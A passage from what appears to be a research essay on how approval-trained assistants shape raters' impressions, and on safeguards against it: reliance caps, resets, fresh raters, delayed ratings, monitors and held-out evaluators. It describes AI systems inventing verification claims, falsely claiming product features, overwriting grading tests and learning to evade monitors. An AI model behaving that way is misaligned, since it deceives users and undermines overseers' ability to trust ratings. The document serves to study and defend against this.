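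The cap also leaves the incentive in place, since building reliance is still rewarded wherever there is enough room below the limit. Merely reducing how much an evaluator's impression counts has a similar result. In the four-message example, the impression makes up half of each rating, and the policy that invents a bank check scores 0.34 higher than the honest one. If the impression made up a tenth of each rating, the gap would shrink to about 0.07, but training would still favour the policy that invents the check. A cap is also hard to enforce, because nobody can set a person's reliance directly and, as Oberman points out, the people who run an institutional cap may themselves be users of the system.

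A reset returns reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds. Cultivating it then pays only if the session is longer than the payback time:

payback time = 1 + ln(stopping level) / ln(γ)

In the numerical case, the stopping level is 0.474, beyond which cultivation is no longer worthwhile even in an unlimited relationship. Cultivation therefore takes 1 + 0.747/0.0513, or about 15.6, rounds to break even, which is why it was worthwhile in a 16-round session but not in a 15-round one. If each cultivating message built reliance ten times as fast, cultivation would break even after about 2.05 rounds and be worthwhile in any session of three rounds or more, so a developer needs some estimate of how fast reliance builds to choose a safe session length.

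Resets do not limit the reliance that a system can build within a session. Starting from zero, reliance can reach 1 − (1 − η)^(τ − 1) by the last of τ rounds, where η is how strongly each message builds it. Over 15 rounds, this is 13 per cent at the slow rate and 77 per cent at the fast one. At the slow rate, a system that maximises approval has no reason to reach that level, but a system that builds reliance for some other reason still can.

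The reset in the theorem acts on the person's reliance, but developers can only wipe the assistant's memory. The person still remembers the previous session and may start the next one with all the trust it created.

None of the three measures undoes steering that has already happened. In Oberman's example, advice can tip a person into a bad situation they can't leave. Under a cap of 5 per cent, the chance of this is at most 5 per cent in any one round, but the chance over 60 rounds can reach about 95 per cent. If an inflated forecast has led the café owner to sign a ten-year lease, wiping the assistant's memory won't cancel the lease. Oberman therefore argues for installing caps and resets at deployment. But a cap limits good advice along with bad, and a reset throws away useful continuity. Neither restores skills people have lost through disuse, such as the owner's ability to build a forecast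 alone.

### Fresh raters and hidden history

With paid raters, a developer can get much closer to the reset in the theorem by giving the next message to a different rater. An early message then can't affect the ratings of later messages by changing the rater's impression. The table applies this change to the four-message example, assuming that every new rater starts with the neutral impression of 0.5 and that a rater who sees the file log judges each message at its true quality.

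| Who rates | Honest policy | Shaping policy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater for the whole session | 2.70 | 3.04 |
| A new rater for each message | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| A new rater for each message, who also sees which files the assistant opened | 2.40 | 2.05 |

Using fresh raters alone produces a tie, because the false claim still impresses whoever reads it first. Fresh raters therefore work best alongside a record of what the assistant did.

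Starting a new conversation provides a fresh rater when the judge is a model, and Temkit recommends doing this for every item. Those tests covered only the effect of a judge's earlier verdicts on its later ones, but an empty context also excludes earlier messages from a policy trying to win the judge over.

A new rater lacks the context of earlier messages. For example, the assistant may say in message thirty only that it has corrected the payroll figure as requested, and a rater who hasn't seen the request can't tell whether that is true or useful. The rater would also miss a contradiction between messages four and thirty, which an attentive owner might catch. One compromise is to give the new rater the owner's requests, the accounts and the file log, but not what the assistant wrote about its own work. Somebody then has to decide what to include, and a summary written by the assistant would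 again give it a way to influence the rater.

Shuffling takes fewer resources. If a rater sees messages from many sessions in random order, any goodwill created by one message affects the ratings of honest and dishonest work alike. The rater's impressions still carry over, but no policy can direct them towards its own later messages. Temkit suggests that developers who can't run separate conversations alternate items that probably deserve a "yes" with ones that probably deserve a "no". The judges' verdicts may still drift. In the tests, an evenly mixed history changed the frequency of "no" by about 10 percentage points, nearly as much as a mostly negative one. For training, drift that affects every policy equally does less damage than drift that a policy can steer, because comparisons between replies largely cancel the shared effect. But shuffling hides mistakes in the order of actions, such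 as when the robot serves dessert before the main course.

Blinding removes particular information, such as earlier scores or the fact that a text is a second attempt. Kapetanovic and colleagues call omitting such irrelevant details the direct safeguard. They also tried keeping the details and neutralising them through the prompt, but on one summarisation task this did not reduce their effect. Showing GPT-4.1 a low earlier score lowered the score it gave by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points when the prompt warned it to ignore the earlier score, and 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis first.

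The warning did better on 219 marketing messages that an earlier model had classified correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false earlier label, its accuracy fell from 76 to 68 per cent without a warning and to 74 per cent with one. A developer would have to test such a warning separately for every task, so leaving out earlier labels is the safer default. However, Kapetanovic and colleagues cite evidence that seeing earlier scores can help human raters use the scale consistently when individual ratings are noisy.

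### Rating the result without the conversation

A rater can also judge the finished forecast without reading the session that produced it, so that the assistant's account of its work cannot influence the rating. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) supports this safeguard. It rewrote the written reasoning of web-browsing agents without changing their actions or observations, and this alone raised the rate at which model judges passed failed attempts by up to 90 per cent. Inventing signs of progress was more effective than changing the style.

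The café owner's forecast shows the limits of the method. The spreadsheet can contain its own false note about a bank check, so separating the result from the conversation helps only if the result itself is free of such claims. Some of the assistant's best work may also be in the conversation, such as the explanation of the tax bill, and a rating of the spreadsheet doesn't count it. A forecast is also hard to judge on sight, because its accuracy becomes clear only when the year's accounts arrive.

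### Ratings after the consequences are known

If the owner waited for those accounts, they would know how the advice turned out instead of having to predict it. An assistant can influence the prediction by sounding confident, but it can't change the results in the accounts that way.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice, since real ones may take months to appear. Their chatbots advised shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features that the shopper couldn't. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper rated the conversation immediately. In the alternative, the shopper first learned whether the purchase met their requirement. The chatbot's messages did not affect how the outcome was simulated, so the chatbot had nothing to gain by trying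 to distort it.

When ratings were given immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome. True utility was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

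| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them. This is good evidence that delayed rating removes a reward for false promises, at least where a single fact determines whether a promise was false.

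It is weaker evidence about impressions that build up over a session, because the conversations were short and the raters still remembered them when they gave the second rating. Goodwill towards a friendly chatbot could make that rating more generous. A different rater who saw only the outcome would avoid this problem. People in the human study who bought nothing also received no further information, so their second ratings would not correct for a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant of Williams and colleagues learned to do something similar, discouraging users from booking. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation.

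Delay also fails if people don't recognise a bad consequence when they see it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending accusations. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another group of similar size, users who sent messages drafted by the assistant often regretted it at once, because the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers could see only what people wrote in the same conversation, so some regret may have come later. But a person who still holds the false belief will probably rate the advice highly however long the developer waits to ask.

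For the café, the wait would be about a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The summer's weather could also make an honest forecast turn out wrong or a careless one turn out right. Developers could average out this luck over many cafés, though this makes each rating less useful and training slower.

### Monitors and held-out evaluators

During training, a monitor can stop a misled evaluator's approval from becoming reward, for example by discarding a highly rated reply that claims a check that doesn't appear in the file log. Williams and colleagues used a veto model in this way, and it helped only partly. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and using the rejected replies as negative examples. None was clearly best, and their advantages didn't add up when combined. In the therapy-like conversations,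 the veto model removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that had passed.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) reports better results. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three settings with known loopholes. In coding, the model could overwrite the tests that graded it. In medical chat, it earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In writing biographies, it could gain more by adding facts than it lost by making them up. They used two kinds of monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a larger language model that read Qwen3-4B's answers.

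In the coding task, most runs still exploited the loophole when the only safeguard was a penalty subtracted each time a monitor fired. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as the real ones, even at 70 per cent accuracy. A policy can't learn a pattern in random mistakes, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Without any monitor, all the runs on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 per cent of those on easier problems, perhaps because honest attempts at the easier ones earned reward more often.

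Wong and colleagues then redesigned the monitoring for the other two settings. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. With the probe, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In medical chat, the simple probe had had no effect, while the redesigned probe cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The redesigned judge cut the rate by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both brought the rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole. For biographies, the redesigned judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the redesigned probe reduced it by only 9.

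These numbers are encouraging, but they come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers knew in advance. Training against a monitor can also teach a policy to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. The monitors here read single answers, but a monitor for impression shaping would need the whole session and the file log, because each message that builds undeserved trust may look harmless by itself.

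Held-out evaluators don't contribute to the reward, so training gives a policy no direct reason to please them. A developer can watch for the point where the training score keeps rising but the held-out score doesn't, as happened with the external measure of counselling quality in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. But different evaluators may share the same weaknesses. In the first three coding runs with a model judge, Wong and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. The accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, fell by between 30 and 34 per cent. The researchers suggest that weak judges or poor prompts may partly explain the drop.

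A held-out evaluator should therefore differ substantively from the training evaluator, for example by having access to the file log or the final outcome. It should also rarely pass failed work. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue that avoiding false passes matters more than overall agreement, since wrongly failing good work usually leads only to a retry. They automatically generated a judge's criteria from attempts with known outcomes, and the rate of false passes on a customer-service benchmark fell from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent. Their argument is more persuasive than this result, because the drop amounts to only three attempts.

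The evaluator also has to stay held out, because a developer who uses its scores to choose between trained versions reintroduces the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues found.

### Tests for impression shaping

Temkit presented each item to a judge with and without a history. A developer can use a similar test to check whether a policy's earlier messages affect the ratings of its later ones. The developer keeps the late messages of a real session fixed. Half the raters read them after the original opening, and the other half read them after an opening in which message four makes no claim about the bank statements. In the four-message example, replacing the false claim with an honest message of quality 0.7 would lower the ratings of the three later messages by about 0.12 each.

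Deleting the opening is easier than rewriting it, but the ratings might then fall because raters lack context. Kapetanovic and colleagues had a related problem: their prompt contained both the earlier score and an attempt number, so they couldn't say how much of the effect came from the score alone. The test should change one thing at a time, and it should use many sessions rather than many ratings of a few sessions. In Temkit's data, differences between items accounted for about two and a half times as much variation as differences between models. Borderline messages are the most informative because judges shifted most where they had been unsure.

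Swapping the evaluator midway is a simpler test that needs no rewriting. If a new rater takes over after message two of the example, the shaping policy's last two ratings fall by 0.34 in total. The honest policy's ratings also fall, by 0.10, because it had earned some trust that the new rater doesn't share. A drop after a swap therefore doesn't prove manipulation. The developer has to compare it with the drop for a policy known to be honest, or give the new rater the file log to check whether the trust was deserved.

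Both tests measure how far an evaluator can be influenced, and they could give a positive result even if the policy had never tried to exploit this. To find out whether it does, a developer can vary how much the policy would gain. The developer could tell it in some sessions that one person will rate everything, and in others that a stranger will rate each message, and could also vary the announced session length. If unsupported claims cluster near the start of long sessions with a single rater, and become rarer when strangers do the rating or few messages remain, the policy is probably building trust for later benefit. Guo and colleagues' robot showed a similar pattern at its last site. The test sessions also need to be long enough for the policy to benefit from the trust it builds.

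Testing the reward model itself requires at least two copies of the same policy. The first is trained against a memoryless reward model and the second against a state-tracking one, with all else equal. Raters who had seen neither copy would use the file logs to count false claims at each position in the session. If only the second copy made more false claims near the start, that would be direct evidence that tracking the evaluator's state had taught it to shape impressions. A third copy, trained with belief correction, could show whether using the same estimate of the evaluator's beliefs can remove the effect.
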